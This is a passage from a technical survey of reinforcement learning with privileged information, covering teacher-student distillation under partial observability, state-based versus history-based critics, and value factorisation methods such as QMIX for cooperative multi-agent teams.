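
O(o | s) = (1 − δ) × O_clear(o | s) + δ × E(o | s).

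O_clear identifies the state, while E can be any distribution, including one that imitates another state's observations. This is a simple model of a camera that usually has a good view but is sometimes blocked or misleading.

Belief contraction error shrinks quickly in this model as the student remembers more frames. With |S| states and L frames of memory, the error is at most 2√|S| × (8δ)^(L/2), so at δ = 0.01 each extra frame multiplies the bound by about 0.28. The bound holds whether the dynamics are deterministic or random.

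Decodability error behaves differently. Under deterministic dynamics, all the probability on one state moves together to a single next state. Clear observations keep concentrating the belief and nothing spreads it out again, so the error fades as the episode goes on. Adding it up over all steps gives a total proportional to δ, however long the episode lasts. The full limit on a distilled student's loss is then

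O(δ) + 2H√|S| × (8δ)^(L/2),

where H is the number of steps. The O(δ) term comes mainly from the start of the episode, before the student has seen much.

These formulas predict the direction of an effect better than its size. The constant in the proof is 1,728, so the formula shows decodability error fading only when δ is below about 0.0006. In practice, the error can fade at much higher noise levels, as it does at δ = 0.15 for the tiger that stays put. With 100 states, 100 steps and δ = 0.01, the window term falls below 0.1 only when the window reaches eight frames.

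Random dynamics can make the student uncertain about the state again at every step. In the extreme case Song and colleagues use for their proof, the state is a fresh coin flip at each of H steps, and a sensor shows it correctly with probability 1 − δ. Naming the state correctly earns a reward of 1/H at each step. The teacher is always right, but a local policy can be right at every step with probability at most (1 − δ)^H, which is 36% for δ = 0.05 and 20 steps. Because the flips are independent, remembering earlier ones cannot raise this limit.

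Any local policy must suffer part of that loss, but copying adds to it. In a seminar talk on the paper, Song compared the best local policy, which always names what the sensor shows, with the distilled student, which copies the average and so names the opposite with probability δ. At δ = 0.1, the best local policy earns 0.9, while the student earns 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The loss can grow in proportion to the length of the episode if one mistake leads to a state the student cannot leave.

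Always taking the more likely action would recover the missing 0.08 in this example. This rule is not safe in general, because the more likely action can be the wrong choice when a rare mistake brings a very large penalty.

### Tests on simulated bodies

Song and colleagues then compared the methods on three simulated locomotion tasks: walker-run, dog-walk and humanoid-walk. They trained each teacher on the full state with the reinforcement learning algorithm MR.Q. The student received the last three camera images and learned by behaviour cloning or DAgger. For comparison, they trained a policy with MR.Q on the images, without privileged information.

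The physics in these tasks is deterministic. DAgger gave the best final performance on all three and took less time than reinforcement learning, even counting the time spent training the teacher. Cloning was competitive on walker-run but fell behind on the two harder tasks. An earlier comparison on 16 tasks, *When Should We Prefer State-to-Visual DAgger Over Visual Reinforcement Learning?* (Mu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found that distillation did not always outperform visual reinforcement learning but had clear advantages on difficult tasks.

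Song and colleagues made the dynamics of humanoid-walk and dog-walk random by adding Gaussian noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They varied the student's memory from two to four frames. Extra frames did not help DAgger, but they sometimes helped reinforcement learning, though training took longer. As the theory predicts, reinforcement learning generally improved relative to distillation as the noise increased, and it did better than distillation at the higher noise levels.

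The evidence for belief contraction as the mechanism is weaker. The stand-in for belief contraction error was the difference between networks that estimated the state from two to five frames and one that used ten. This difference shrank only slightly with more frames, and it was largest on dog-walk, the task where reinforcement learning came closest to the best result. So the experiments support the claim that randomness favours reinforcement learning, but they don't confirm that belief contraction explains how well reinforcement learning does on each task.

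Song and colleagues also tested whether a few frames determine the state. Networks trained to predict the state from up to five frames made their largest errors early in the episode. The hardest parts to predict were mostly the angular velocities of limbs. On a scale where always guessing the average would score about 1, the error was 0.82 for the left ankle's angular velocity and 0.006 for the left elbow's angle. Successive images should reveal velocity, so part of this error may come from the networks and not from missing information. They acknowledge that the test cannot separate these two causes.

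### The best teacher to copy may come from a noisier world

The next experiment fixed the motor noise in the student's environment at 0.2 and varied the noise used to train the teacher from 0.1 to 0.5. Some teachers trained with more noise than 0.2 produced better students than the teacher trained at 0.2, even though that teacher's noise level matched the student's. The improvement was large on humanoid-walk and small on dog-walk.

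Song and colleagues explain this by how differently the teacher acts in states that the student confuses. Decodability error counts all uncertainty about the state, even about details that never affect the teacher's action, such as the colour of a hidden parked car. A better measure is action-prediction error:

Aₜ = E[1 − maxₐ m(a | hₜ)],

where m is the average of the teacher's action probabilities over the belief. The limit on the student's loss still holds with Aₜ in place of Dₜ.

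Training the teacher with motor noise may lower this error by discouraging actions that work only when executed precisely. A teacher with perfect motors can place a foot at the very edge of safe ground, and can choose quite different footholds in two nearly identical states. A teacher with noisy motors does better with actions that still work when slightly disturbed, and these are more likely to work in similar states too. The measurements fit this account, since teachers whose actions were easier to predict broadly produced better students. But too much noise may leave some states with no safe action, and the teacher's choices may diverge again. The benefit also disappeared when the student's environment had no motor noise, where the teacher trained without noise was the best one to copy.

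### When the history settles the state

The case for distillation is strongest when the history always reveals the state. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, call this the deterministic filter condition. The first observation must identify the starting state. After that, the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together identify the current state. The dynamics may still be random, as long as the observations reveal the outcome.

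The method trains a teacher on the full state, which is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Separately, it uses the simulator's record of true states to learn a decoder, a function that works out the current state from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. At deployment, the student applies the decoder at each step of its history and takes the action the teacher would take in the decoded state. If the probability that the decoder makes any mistake in an episode is at most ε, the student's expected total reward is at most Hε lower than the teacher's, where H is the number of steps and each step's reward is at most 1.

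Cai and colleagues proved that the data and computing time needed grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. Without privileged information, the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of recent steps needed to identify the state. For example, suppose a lock has four buttons, opens after the correct sequence of ten presses, and gives no sign of progress. There are 4¹⁰ possible sequences, or about a million. A learner that can see the mechanism during training can find the right button for each step separately, in at most 40 tries in total. It can then enter the code without seeing the mechanism, because it can work out its place in the sequence from its own past presses.

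Distillation had the highest average reward on all eight sets of small random problems that met the condition, though often by less than the spread in the results. Cai and colleagues also showed that distillation can fail without the condition, even with unlimited data and only one decision to make. Song and colleagues studied cases between these two, where the history nearly determines the state. Their results suggest that distillation keeps its advantage when the remaining uncertainty shrinks over time.

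Teams need a stronger condition. Cai and colleagues' guarantee extends to several agents if each can identify the state from the information available to it. If only the agents' pooled histories identify the state, finding even an equilibrium (a joint policy that no agent gains by abandoning) is PSPACE-hard in general, with or without access to the state during training. Nobody knows an efficient algorithm for PSPACE-hard problems.

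### What memory cannot recover

If nothing the student has observed depends on the hidden fact, its belief stays where it started. An agent that looks at the two closed doors a thousand times still gives each a 50% chance of hiding the prize. In the bit-string example from *PAST*, even a perfect record of the earlier bits leaves the odds of the last one at 50/50. Memory also can't reveal a car that has been behind the van since before the student arrived. Even with a larger memory, or a network trained to reconstruct the global state from the history, the student can only guess from what is usual in such places.

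Even when the history contains the information, a student has to learn to keep it. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out the least a student must remember to copy a given teacher, assuming that the history determines what the teacher does (*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*). In one task, a robot briefly sees which of two sides to grasp an object from and which of two slots to put it in, and then waits. The robot has to remember two bits until it grasps the object, one bit until it places the object, and none afterwards. In another task, the object has one of up to 512 hidden masses, but the teacher acts the same way for all of them, so the student does not need to remember the mass.

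A longer wait does not increase these requirements, but it makes learning to meet them harder. On a standard memory test with a delay of 100 steps, none of 32 training runs learned to hold two or three bits. In the hardest version of the grasping task from camera images, training the memory to predict the teacher's later behaviour raised the number of runs that kept the necessary information from none to six out of eight, and the robot's success rate from 8% to 57%.

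## Is it safe to use the global state only in the critic?

Using the global state only in the critic can still train the wrong behaviour if the critic's scores don't suit an actor that has less information. This method looks safer than training a student to copy a teacher that sees the state, because the actor chooses its own actions from its own history and receives only a score for each one. Many engineers treat the critic's inputs as an implementation detail.

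The average update for agent i is proportional to

gᵢ = E[Q × ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)],

where E averages over the states, histories and actions that the current policies produce. The second factor depends only on the agent's own history and action. Four choices of Q are common:

- A local-history critic, Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), sees what agent i has seen and done.
- A joint-history critic, Q(**h**, **a**), sees every agent's history and action.
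- A state-based critic, Q(s, **a**), sees the state and the actions but no histories.
- A history-state critic, Q(**h**, s, **a**), sees all of these.

Each Q is the team's expected future reward given the information in the brackets. Lyu and colleagues compared all four critics assuming that each had learned its exact values for the current policies. No real critic does this, but the assumption separates errors caused by a critic's inputs from errors caused by imperfect learning.

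### Sharing histories does not change the average update

A joint-history critic knows what an agent's teammates saw and did, so one might expect it to teach better coordination. On average, it gives exactly the same update as a local-history critic. The local value is the joint value averaged over everything agent i cannot see:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) = E[Q(**h**, **a**) | hᵢ, aᵢ].

The factor ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) is the same in every situation that shares hᵢ and aᵢ, so averaging the updates over those situations replaces the joint value with the local one.

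Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) first proved this in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their proof cuts histories off at a fixed length so that the frequency of each history converges. The 2024 proof allows histories of any length but needs a discount factor below 1, and it gives later steps less weight in the average. Most practical code skips that weighting, which adds a bias that Lyu and colleagues expect to be minor.

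The equality means that a joint-history critic doesn't train separate agents towards a plan that only a central controller could carry out, but it also means that the critic can't correct poor coordination. In the Climb Game, two agents each choose one of three actions. They earn 11 if both choose the first, lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 5 if both choose the third. If agent 2 chooses at random, agent 1's first action earns an average of (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, and its third earns (0 + 6 + 5)/3, or about 3.7. The joint-history critic has learned that the first action earns 11, but only when agent 2 also chooses its first action. Across 50 runs per method, agents with either type of critic settled on the third action, while a controller that chose both actions learned the pair that earns 11.

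### A better-informed critic gives noisier updates

The local and joint critics produce the same updates on average, but individual updates vary more with the joint critic. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with a breakfast game in which one agent chooses cereal or pickles and the other chooses milk or vodka. Cereal with milk earns 3, pickles with vodka earn 1, and the other combinations earn 0. If the second agent picks its drink at random, a local critic always scores cereal at 1.5, while a joint critic scores it at 3 or 0, depending on the drink.

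Teammates' observations add noise too. In another of their games, each agent sees a random bit and must guess the bit the other one saw. The team earns 10 if both are right, loses 10 if both are wrong, and otherwise gets 0. Neither agent has any information about the other's bit, so a local critic always gives a score of 0. The joint critic's scores are 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, so their variance is 50. Lyu and colleagues proved that, with exact critics, the gradient's variance is never lower with a joint-history critic than with a local one.

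This contradicts the common intuition that a critic with more information makes training steadier. The joint critic's score is more precise, but it is for a situation that the actor can't tell apart from others. The intuition does hold for training the critic itself, because a joint critic can learn the value of cereal with milk from a few samples, whereas a local critic has to average rewards that jump between 3 and 0. With a joint critic, the actor has to do this averaging during its own training instead.

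Noise of this kind gets worse when teammates are exploring or have learned bad habits. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) call this problem centralised-decentralised mismatch in *DOP*. In their simplest example, three agents each choose one of 14 actions, and the team gets 10 for one particular combination and −10 for any other. Suppose one agent chooses correctly while its teammates choose at random. Both teammates choose correctly in only one of 14 × 14 = 196 cases, so the joint critic scores the agent's correct action at 10 in that case and −10 in the other 195. The average is about −9.9, compared with −10 for a wrong action, so the agent has to learn from a difference of about 0.1 despite the rare jumps to 10. An exact local critic would score the correct action at about −9.9 every time.

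Wang and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which one agent's poor choices lower the scores of its teammates' good actions. The teammates then choose those actions less often, which lowers the scores of the first agent's good actions. The joint critic adds noise, but it is only partly responsible for the loop. Because the average updates are the same with either kind of critic, local critics would produce the same loop on average, as they did in the Climb Game.

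Their remedy is to build the joint critic as a weighted sum of one term per agent, a form of value factorisation, and to update each agent using only its own term. Teammates' current actions then no longer affect the update, though their histories still can. In the 14-action game, the method learned less accurate values than its competitors but had much lower gradient variance and performed better. On one map of a StarCraft benchmark, policies trained with COMA got worse after 2 million steps, whereas a version of DOP that differed only in its critic converged. In another task, five agents had to gather at a landmark within 25 steps to earn 10 instead of −10. Methods with an undivided critic found the solution but later lost it, while DOP kept it. These comparisons fit the noise explanation, but DOP may also have done better because a factored critic is a simpler function to learn.

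### How a state-based critic undervalues looking

Noise averages out over enough samples, but bias does not. A state-based critic can introduce bias, as the two doors show.

Actor-critic methods often score an action by its advantage, meaning how much better things went than the critic expected. The usual one-step estimate is

A = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the immediate reward and V is the critic's estimate of future reward. A state-based critic's estimate V(s) depends only on where the prize is. Peeking doesn't move the prize, so without discounting its advantage is

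−0.1 + V(s) − V(s) = −0.1.

The result is the same however well the agent uses what it sees. The reward includes a penalty for peeking, but the benefit is knowledge, which is in the agent's history but not in the state. Peeking and then choosing correctly actually beats guessing by 0.9.

A negative advantage for peeking does not by itself make the agent stop, because the updates depend on how peeking compares with guessing. Suppose the agent already opens the correct door after every peek, and that it peeks in a fraction p of episodes and guesses in the rest. It earns 0.9p on average, and a critic trained on one-step estimates settles at V(s) = 0.9p. A guess earns 0 on average, so its average advantage is −0.9p. Peeking has an advantage of −0.1, which is higher than that of guessing only if p is more than 1/9. If the agent peeks in fewer than one episode in nine, the updates make peeking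 rarer still, even though the agent already acts correctly after a peek.

A history-state critic removes this threshold because it has separate values for the situations before and after the peek, 0.9p and 1 respectively. The advantage of peeking becomes −0.1 + 1 − 0.9p, or 0.9 − 0.9p. Guessing still has an average advantage of −0.9p, so the advantage of peeking is higher by 0.9 whatever the value of p.

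| Share of episodes in which the agent peeks | Average advantage of guessing, either critic | Advantage of peeking, state-based critic | Advantage of peeking, history-state critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.045 | −0.1 | 0.855 |
| 50% | −0.45 | −0.1 | 0.45 |

The general reason for the bias is that a state-based critic averages over the wrong things. When an actor updates its policy for a joint history **h**, the scores it receives average out to

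Σₛ P(s | **h**) Q(s, **a**).

This is a problem because Q(s, **a**) averages over all the histories with which agents reach s, rather than giving the value of taking **a** in s after a particular history **h**. At the doors, the value of the state averages episodes in which the agent knows where the prize is with episodes in which it doesn't.

Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2022) proved in *A Deeper Understanding of State-Based Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can bias both the values and the gradient. Their analysis covers finite episodes, with or without discounting, so it applies to the two-door example. The 2024 paper extends it to infinite episodes with a discount below 1. Its proof uses two joint histories that lead to the same belief about the state, but after which the agents act differently. The true values of the two histories therefore differ, but averaging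 Q(s, **a**) over that belief gives the same number for both.

The two-agent tiger problem shows how large the error can be. In the version that Lyu and colleagues use, the team receives a penalty of 2 for each round of listening. It earns 20 if both agents open the safe door, loses 50 if both open the tiger's door, and loses 100 if they open different doors. Suppose each agent listens twice, then opens the door that the sounds it heard favour, choosing at random if they conflict. This policy has a value of −16.175 at the start of the episode. The state-based critic gives joint listening a value of −18.175 at every point in the episode, wherever the tiger is. The difference is exactly the penalty for listening, just as the state-based advantage of peeking is exactly the penalty for peeking.

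Now suppose both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, so the chance that it is there is 99.9%. Listening once more and then opening the right-hand door is worth 0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 50 − 2, or about 17.9. (Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the penalty for the extra listen.) The state-based value is still −18.175.

A state-based critic introduces no bias if the state contains everything the actors use. Lyu and colleagues (2022) give one such case, in which each agent reacts only to its latest observation and the state fully determines that observation. Both conditions matter. If the sensors are noisy, the same state can produce different observations and therefore different behaviour, even from agents without memory.

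### What the history-state critic costs

Adding the state to the histories leaves the average update unchanged, because

Σₛ P(s | **h**) Q(**h**, s, **a**) = Q(**h**, **a**).

Baisero and Amato proposed this kind of critic for single agents in 2021, and Lyu and colleagues extended the result to teams. The critic still scores a lucky guess at +1 and an unlucky one at −1, but an agent that hasn't peeked is equally likely to make either, so the scores average to the correct value of 0. The state-based critic scores guesses the same way, and its error in the door example is in the value it assigns to peeking.

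The history-state critic is noisier, however. Its scores for a guess are +1 and −1, which have a variance of 1, whereas a history-based critic always scores a guess at 0. With exact values, the joint-history critic's gradient variance is at least as high as the local-history critic's, and the history-state critic's is at least as high as the joint-history critic's. A state-based critic has no fixed place in this order, but when its values are unbiased, its gradient variance is at least as high as the joint-history critic's. It can therefore never be better than the joint-history critic on both bias and variance.

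These results don't account for how hard the values are to learn. A local-history critic has the best theoretical properties but tends to be the hardest to train, because it must summarise long histories and average over teammates whose policies keep changing. Values are easier to learn from the state, which is usually compact. Choosing a critic in practice therefore means weighing the error from imperfect training against the noise and bias that would remain even with a perfectly trained critic.

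### How the critics compare in experiments

Lyu and colleagues tested the critics on a wide range of team tasks, usually with 20 training runs per method. Local-history and joint-history critics usually performed about the same, as their equal average updates would suggest. Where they differed, the local critics mostly did better.

In the tiger problem, agents with a joint-history critic stopped listening and opened a prearranged door at the first step. This earns ½ × 20 − ½ × 50 = −15 on average and avoids the penalty of 100 for opening different doors. Agents with local critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, because agents whose policies keep shifting rarely open the correct door together. In a maze where two agents earn rewards for reaching new cells, the best plan is to take different paths, but with a joint-history critic both agents took the longer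 one. Local critics were also more reliable in three navigation tasks. In a pursuit task, where the agents must catch a moving target simultaneously, the joint-history critic fell behind when the grid was enlarged from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12 cells. A larger grid gives each teammate more possible observations, which adds noise to the joint critic's scores.

State-based critics did worst where agents had to work out something they could not currently see. In a predator-and-prey task, the history-state critic clearly beat critics that used only the state or only the histories, especially late in training. Lyu and colleagues also point to box pushing and the maze, where agents see only nearby cells and have to estimate where their teammates are. A state-based critic gives the agents no incentive to gather that information.

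The state-based critic did best on most of the StarCraft scenarios tested. Each unit sees everything within a certain distance, and units further away seldom affect what it should do. In such tasks, long histories mostly give the critic redundant input. The bias from using the state is also small in a task where two agents must meet on a grid but can't see each other. The agents can always go to the same prearranged cell and wait there, which takes no memory.

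A biased critic occasionally helped. In one task, two agents had to push a box together, earning 10 for a nearby target and 100 for a distant one. Agents trained with history-based critics settled for the nearby target, because neither gained by heading for the distant one alone. Agents trained with the state-based critic reached the distant target. But bias isn't a reliable remedy for poor coordination, since nothing ensures that it will favor better actions. In a recycling task where large items needed two agents, the team didn't learn to collect them with any of the critics.

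Lyu and colleagues recommend the history-state critic as the default for an unfamiliar task. It performed about as well as the alternatives on most tasks and usually better on the more complicated or less observable ones, even though its gradient is the noisiest in theory.

### The case for letting the critic see more

The equality of the average updates applies to critics that have learned their values exactly, so it does not rule out a benefit from privileged information. The main argument for giving the critic the state is that it makes those values easier to learn. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) makes part of this argument precise for a single agent.

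An agent with limited memory can't tell some histories apart, a problem known as aliasing. For example, an agent that remembers only the tiger's latest sound can't tell whether a sound on the left is the first it has heard or came after ten on the right.

Aliasing causes trouble because critics usually learn from their own predictions, adjusting the estimate for one step using the estimate for a later one. This works if the critic's input determines the probabilities of what comes next. The state and the memory together determine these probabilities, but the memory alone often doesn't, so a critic that sees only the memory can settle on wrong values even with unlimited data.

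Lambrechts and colleagues derived upper limits on the error of both critics. Each limit includes terms for finite training, for the restricted form of the critic, and for a mismatch between the situations the critic trains on and the later ones it uses for its predictions. The critic without the state has one more term:

ε_alias = 2/(1 − γ) × ‖E[Σₖ γᵏᵐ d(b̂ₖₘ, bₖₘ)]‖.

Here b is the belief based on the full history, b̂ is the belief based on the memory alone, d is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, and m is the number of steps between the two estimates. The outer bars denote an average over the memories the agent starts from. The term closely resembles belief contraction error, and it disappears when the critic receives the state as well as the memory. A similar term disappears from the bound on how much worse the final policy is than the best policy with the same memory.

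The result is more useful for identifying the source of the error than for estimating its size. For an agent that remembers only the latest sound after listening to a stationary tiger for a long time, the average distance d is 0.255, half the belief contraction error. With γ = 0.9 and m = 1, the aliasing term is 20 × 2.55 = 51, but no value can exceed 10 because the theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1 per step. The analysis also assumes that the critic is linear in a fixed set of features and that the rule for updating the memory doesn't change during training, whereas most deep learning systems learn their memory. The critic with the state may also do worse on another term, because the actor has to fit its update to scores that vary with a state it can't see. This is another form of the noise that Lyu and colleagues describe.

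Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, showed that the extra input need not be the full state. Let i be any signal generated from the current state, such as one hidden coordinate or a second camera view. If the critic also keeps the history, then

E[Q(h, i, a) | h] = Q(h, a),

and the average update stays correct. The signal can even be the action of a teacher that sees the state. At the two doors, that action reveals where the prize is, and copying it would teach the agent to guess. As an input to a critic that also sees the history, it does no such harm, because the critic still gives peeking its full value.

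This guarantee doesn't identify which signals help. Ebi and colleagues propose two tests. The first can be run before training and checks whether a signal is related to future reward in ways that the history and action don't already explain. The second compares the prediction errors of critics trained with and without the signal. They tried both in a small artificial world whose states have five features. The agent received the first two, while the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. Over ten runs, the total reward collected in test episodes during training averaged 106,000 with no privileged signal, 108,000 when the critic also received the irrelevant third feature, 123,000 when it received the two that mattered, and 119,000 when it received all five. The standard deviations were about 16,000 to 18,000, so the difference between 123,000 and 119,000 could be chance.

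They also compared critics on twelve benchmark tasks, with 20 runs each. In Heaven-Hell, where the agent has to find out which of two exits is good, the history-state critic did slightly better than one with the history and a partial signal, and both did better than the state-only critic. The critic with the partial signal did better than the one with the full state on two memory tasks set in four rooms. In a card-matching task, the critic with the full state had trouble converging, probably because so much of its input was irrelevant. A critic with only the history did best on one task, so privileged information doesn't always help, even when it introduces no bias.

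These favourable results are compatible with the bias result because the critics see different things.

| Analysis | Actor uses | Critic sees | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, state-based | Its history | State only | Average update can be wrong |
| Lyu and colleagues, history-state | Its history | All histories and the state | Average update correct, but noisier |
| Lambrechts and colleagues | Its limited memory | The same memory and the state | No error from aliasing |
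| Ebi and colleagues | Its history | The same history and a signal from the state | Average update correct |

The bias arises when the critic receives the global state instead of the history. A critic can safely receive more information than the actor, as long as that includes everything the actor uses to choose its actions.

### Using hindsight as privileged information

Privileged information can come from a recording of an episode as well as from a simulator. A robot with delayed sensors acts on an old observation, but the recording later shows the state at the time it acted. López and Cruz (2026) used this in *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* With a fixed delay of τ steps, the actor at time t sees only the state from time t − τ. After the episode, the state at t is recovered from the observation that arrived at t + τ. The critic trains on both the old observation and the recovered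 state, while the actor still uses only the old observation.

This critic receives everything the actor receives, so it avoids the mistake made by a state-only critic. The recovered state also contains no information about the consequences of the action the critic is scoring. The guarantee of Ebi and colleagues requires this, because it covers only information about the current state. But the result of Lambrechts and colleagues doesn't fully apply. If the delay is two steps or more, the critic's input leaves out some observations that are still on their way to the actor. The critic therefore can't always determine the probabilities of what the actor will receive next, and some aliasing remains. The evidence for the method is experimental.

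López and Cruz tested the hindsight critic on eight simulated control tasks with delays of up to 16 steps, training each method 20 times per delay. They combined performance across delays into a score from 0 to 1. Compared with the standard algorithm SAC, the hindsight critic raised the score from 0.182 to 0.634 on Pendulum, where a pole must be swung up and balanced, and from 0.034 to 0.237 on HalfCheetah, a running task. The hindsight critic beat SAC on six of the eight tasks, sometimes by very little, and had the highest score of all six algorithms on four. At a delay of 16 steps, it too struggled to learn satisfactory behaviour.

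The experiments also included actors that received a list of the actions they had taken during the delay. With this list, ordinary SAC scored 0.813 on Pendulum and 0.862 on Reacher, an arm-control task, compared with 0.634 and 0.490 for the hindsight critic without the list. On HalfCheetah, the critic helped slightly more than the list, and using both gave 0.406, well above either alone. A better critic can train the actor to make better use of an old observation, but on Reacher it could not make up for the missing list of recent actions.

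## What is lost when a joint plan is split among separate agents?

A team can fail to copy a teacher even when every agent sees the global state. Li and colleagues illustrate this in their paper on the training method MAGPO, using three agents that must each output a whole number so that the total is 10. The teacher chooses the numbers one after another. It picks 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, 3 for the second, and whatever brings the total to 10 for the third, so it always succeeds.

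The students have to choose without knowing one another's choices. Each learns how often the teacher used each number in its own position. The first and third students each output 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the second always outputs 3.

| Numbers | Total | How often the teacher plays them | How often the copies play them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 3 | 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 3, 3, 4 | 10 | 50% | 25% |
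| 3, 3, 3 | 9 | never | 25% |
| 4, 3, 4 | 11 | never | 25% |

Separate students that copy the teacher succeed only half the time because, unlike the teacher, they cannot make one agent's action depend on another's. This difference is called policy asymmetry.

More training would not help, because the imitation loss has a floor here too. Write τᵢ for the teacher's action probabilities for agent i alone. The divergence between the teacher and a team of separate students splits into two parts:

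KL(τ‖∏ᵢ σᵢ) = Σᵢ KL(τᵢ‖σᵢ) + [Σᵢ H(Aᵢ) − H(**A**)].

Training can reduce the first sum to zero. It can't reduce the bracket, which measures how strongly the teacher's choices for different agents depend on one another and doesn't involve the student policies. In this example the bracket equals ln 2 + 0 + ln 2 − ln 2 = ln 2, the same floor as at the two doors. The third student lacks one bit about the first agent's number, just as the student at the doors lacked one bit about where the prize was.

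### A fixed convention restores success

If the teacher always chose 4, 3, 3, each student could copy its part exactly and the team would always succeed. The loss therefore comes from copying a randomised joint plan, not from decentralisation as such. Any team that shares a reward and sees the full state can agree in advance on one best joint action for each state without losing anything, because mixing several equally good ones cannot raise the average reward. Even a partial preference helps. If the teacher picked 4 for the first agent 90% of the time, the students would succeed 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time.

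The agents still have to find a convention. Li and colleagues describe three agents learning without a teacher. All three output 3, for a total of 9, and each may respond by raising its number to 4, which gives 12. A joint teacher avoids this trial and error, and MAGPO keeps the teacher close to policies that students acting separately can reproduce.

### When every convention falls short

Conventions work less well when agents have private observations. *AgentMixer* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes two agents that must cross to opposite sides through either of two passages. Each passage has room for two small agents or one big one. The agents' sizes change between episodes, and neither agent can see the other's size.

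For example, suppose each agent is small half the time, independently of the other. The team loses 2 points for using the longer passage and 20 for a jam. A controller that knows both sizes sends both agents through the short passage when both are small, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it sends one the long way, so the team loses ¾ × 2 = 1.5 points on average.

Separate agents can rule out jams only if each always uses its own passage, whatever its size. Two big agents must take different passages, and a small agent must avoid the passage a big partner would use, because its partner might be big. This convention has a cost of 2 every time. Any other fixed pair of policies causes a jam for at least one of the four combinations of sizes, so its average cost is at least 20/4 = 5. Randomising between policies cannot do better than the best fixed pair, so 2 is the lowest average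 cost that separate agents can achieve.

Copying the controller is worse than following the convention. Suppose the controller always picks the second agent for the long passage when one is needed. When the second agent is small, the controller sends it through the short passage half the time, depending on the first agent's size. A second agent that copies the controller can't observe that size, so when it is small it takes the short passage at random half the time and sometimes meets a big partner there. The team's average penalty rises to 4. Of the 2.5 increase over the controller's penalty, private observations account for 0.5 and copying for 2.

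*Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019) shows that such losses can arise when a change in the other agents' observations would change the controller's action, even though one agent's own observation stays the same. Under the paper's assumptions, students trained with DAgger incur this loss no matter how many rounds of training they receive.

### Learning individual values that fit together

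A team can also learn without a joint teacher, by using value factorisation, which builds the team's value from the agents' individual values. The aim is to satisfy the Individual-Global-Max condition, or IGM:

argmax Q(**h**, **a**) = (argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)).

Here argmax means the action with the highest value. If the condition holds, each agent can pick its own highest-valued action, and together these choices form the joint action with the highest team value.

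The simplest method, VDN, adds the individual values together. QMIX uses the state-reading mixing network described earlier, whose non-negative weights ensure that

∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i.

This guarantees IGM, but it also limits which team values QMIX can represent.

The sum-to-ten task shows both the limit and why it may do no harm. If the second agent's number is fixed at 3 and the other two agents can each choose 3 or 4, raising the first number to 4 helps when the third is 3 and hurts when it is 4. A QMIX mixer cannot represent this, because it has to rank the first agent's two actions the same way whatever the third agent does. If the training data cover all four combinations equally, the closest fit gives one successful combination its correct value of 1 and the other three a value of ⅓, although one of those three also succeeds and should also have a value of 1. The agents still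 always succeed, because choosing the highest value acts as a convention that leads them all to the combination worth 1.

### What the mixer can do with hidden state

Hong, Jin and Tang (2022), in *Rethinking Individual Global Max in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that IGM decomposition is lossy when the best joint action depends on state information that no agent's history reveals. In their proof, two states look identical to every agent. Each agent's values depend only on its history, so it prefers the same action in both states. If the best joint action differs between the states, the agents must fail to choose it in at least one of them.

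*When Cooperation Must Change* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this limit with a theorem. Suppose two situations give every agent the same history, but no joint action is acceptable in both. Any team of separate agents then fails with probability at least one half in at least one of the situations. This is because the team chooses each joint action with the same probability in both situations. The two sets of acceptable actions don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. The limit applies to a single decision. Agents that can gather information beforehand may avoid it, because their histories then differ.

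Hong and colleagues also argue that the decomposition error builds up during training. QMIX learns from its own predictions, so an error at a late step spreads to earlier ones. If the decomposition adds an error e at every step, the total approaches e/(1 − γ), or 100e at γ = 0.99. Their remedy, IGM-DA, first uses a mixing network to train agents that see the global state, then uses DAgger to train local agents to imitate them, so the decomposition error enters only once.

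They tested this on six StarCraft maps with the units' sight range set to zero, so that each unit knew only its own attributes and available actions. IGM-DA raised QMIX's average win rate from 47.8% to 68.9%. It raised the average from 41.0% to 63.1% for QPLEX, a factorisation method designed to represent every team value that satisfies IGM. The gains were smaller with longer sight ranges. These results fit the argument about accumulating errors, but the gains could also come from imitation changing what the local agents learn from. One weakness of the remedy, which Hong and colleagues derive, is that the student averages the choices of agents that see the state, so at the two doors it would learn to guess.

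Their criticism judges the agents against the best action in each true state, which local agents often cannot know. Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use a fairer standard. In their version of IGM, the agents' choices must match

argmax Σₛ P(s | **h**) Q(**h**, s, **a**),

the joint action with the best average value over the states that the pooled histories leave possible. Even this can be out of reach. At the bridge, the pooled histories reveal both sizes, and the best action for a small agent depends on the size it cannot see.

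QMIX's values always satisfy this version of IGM because its mixer gives the same joint action the highest value in every state. The state can change the team's predicted return, but not which action has the highest value for each agent. Marchesini and colleagues proved that giving the mixer the state therefore adds no bias to QMIX. They proved the same for QPLEX, but their proof does not extend to WQMIX, a QMIX variant that gives more weight to better joint actions during training.

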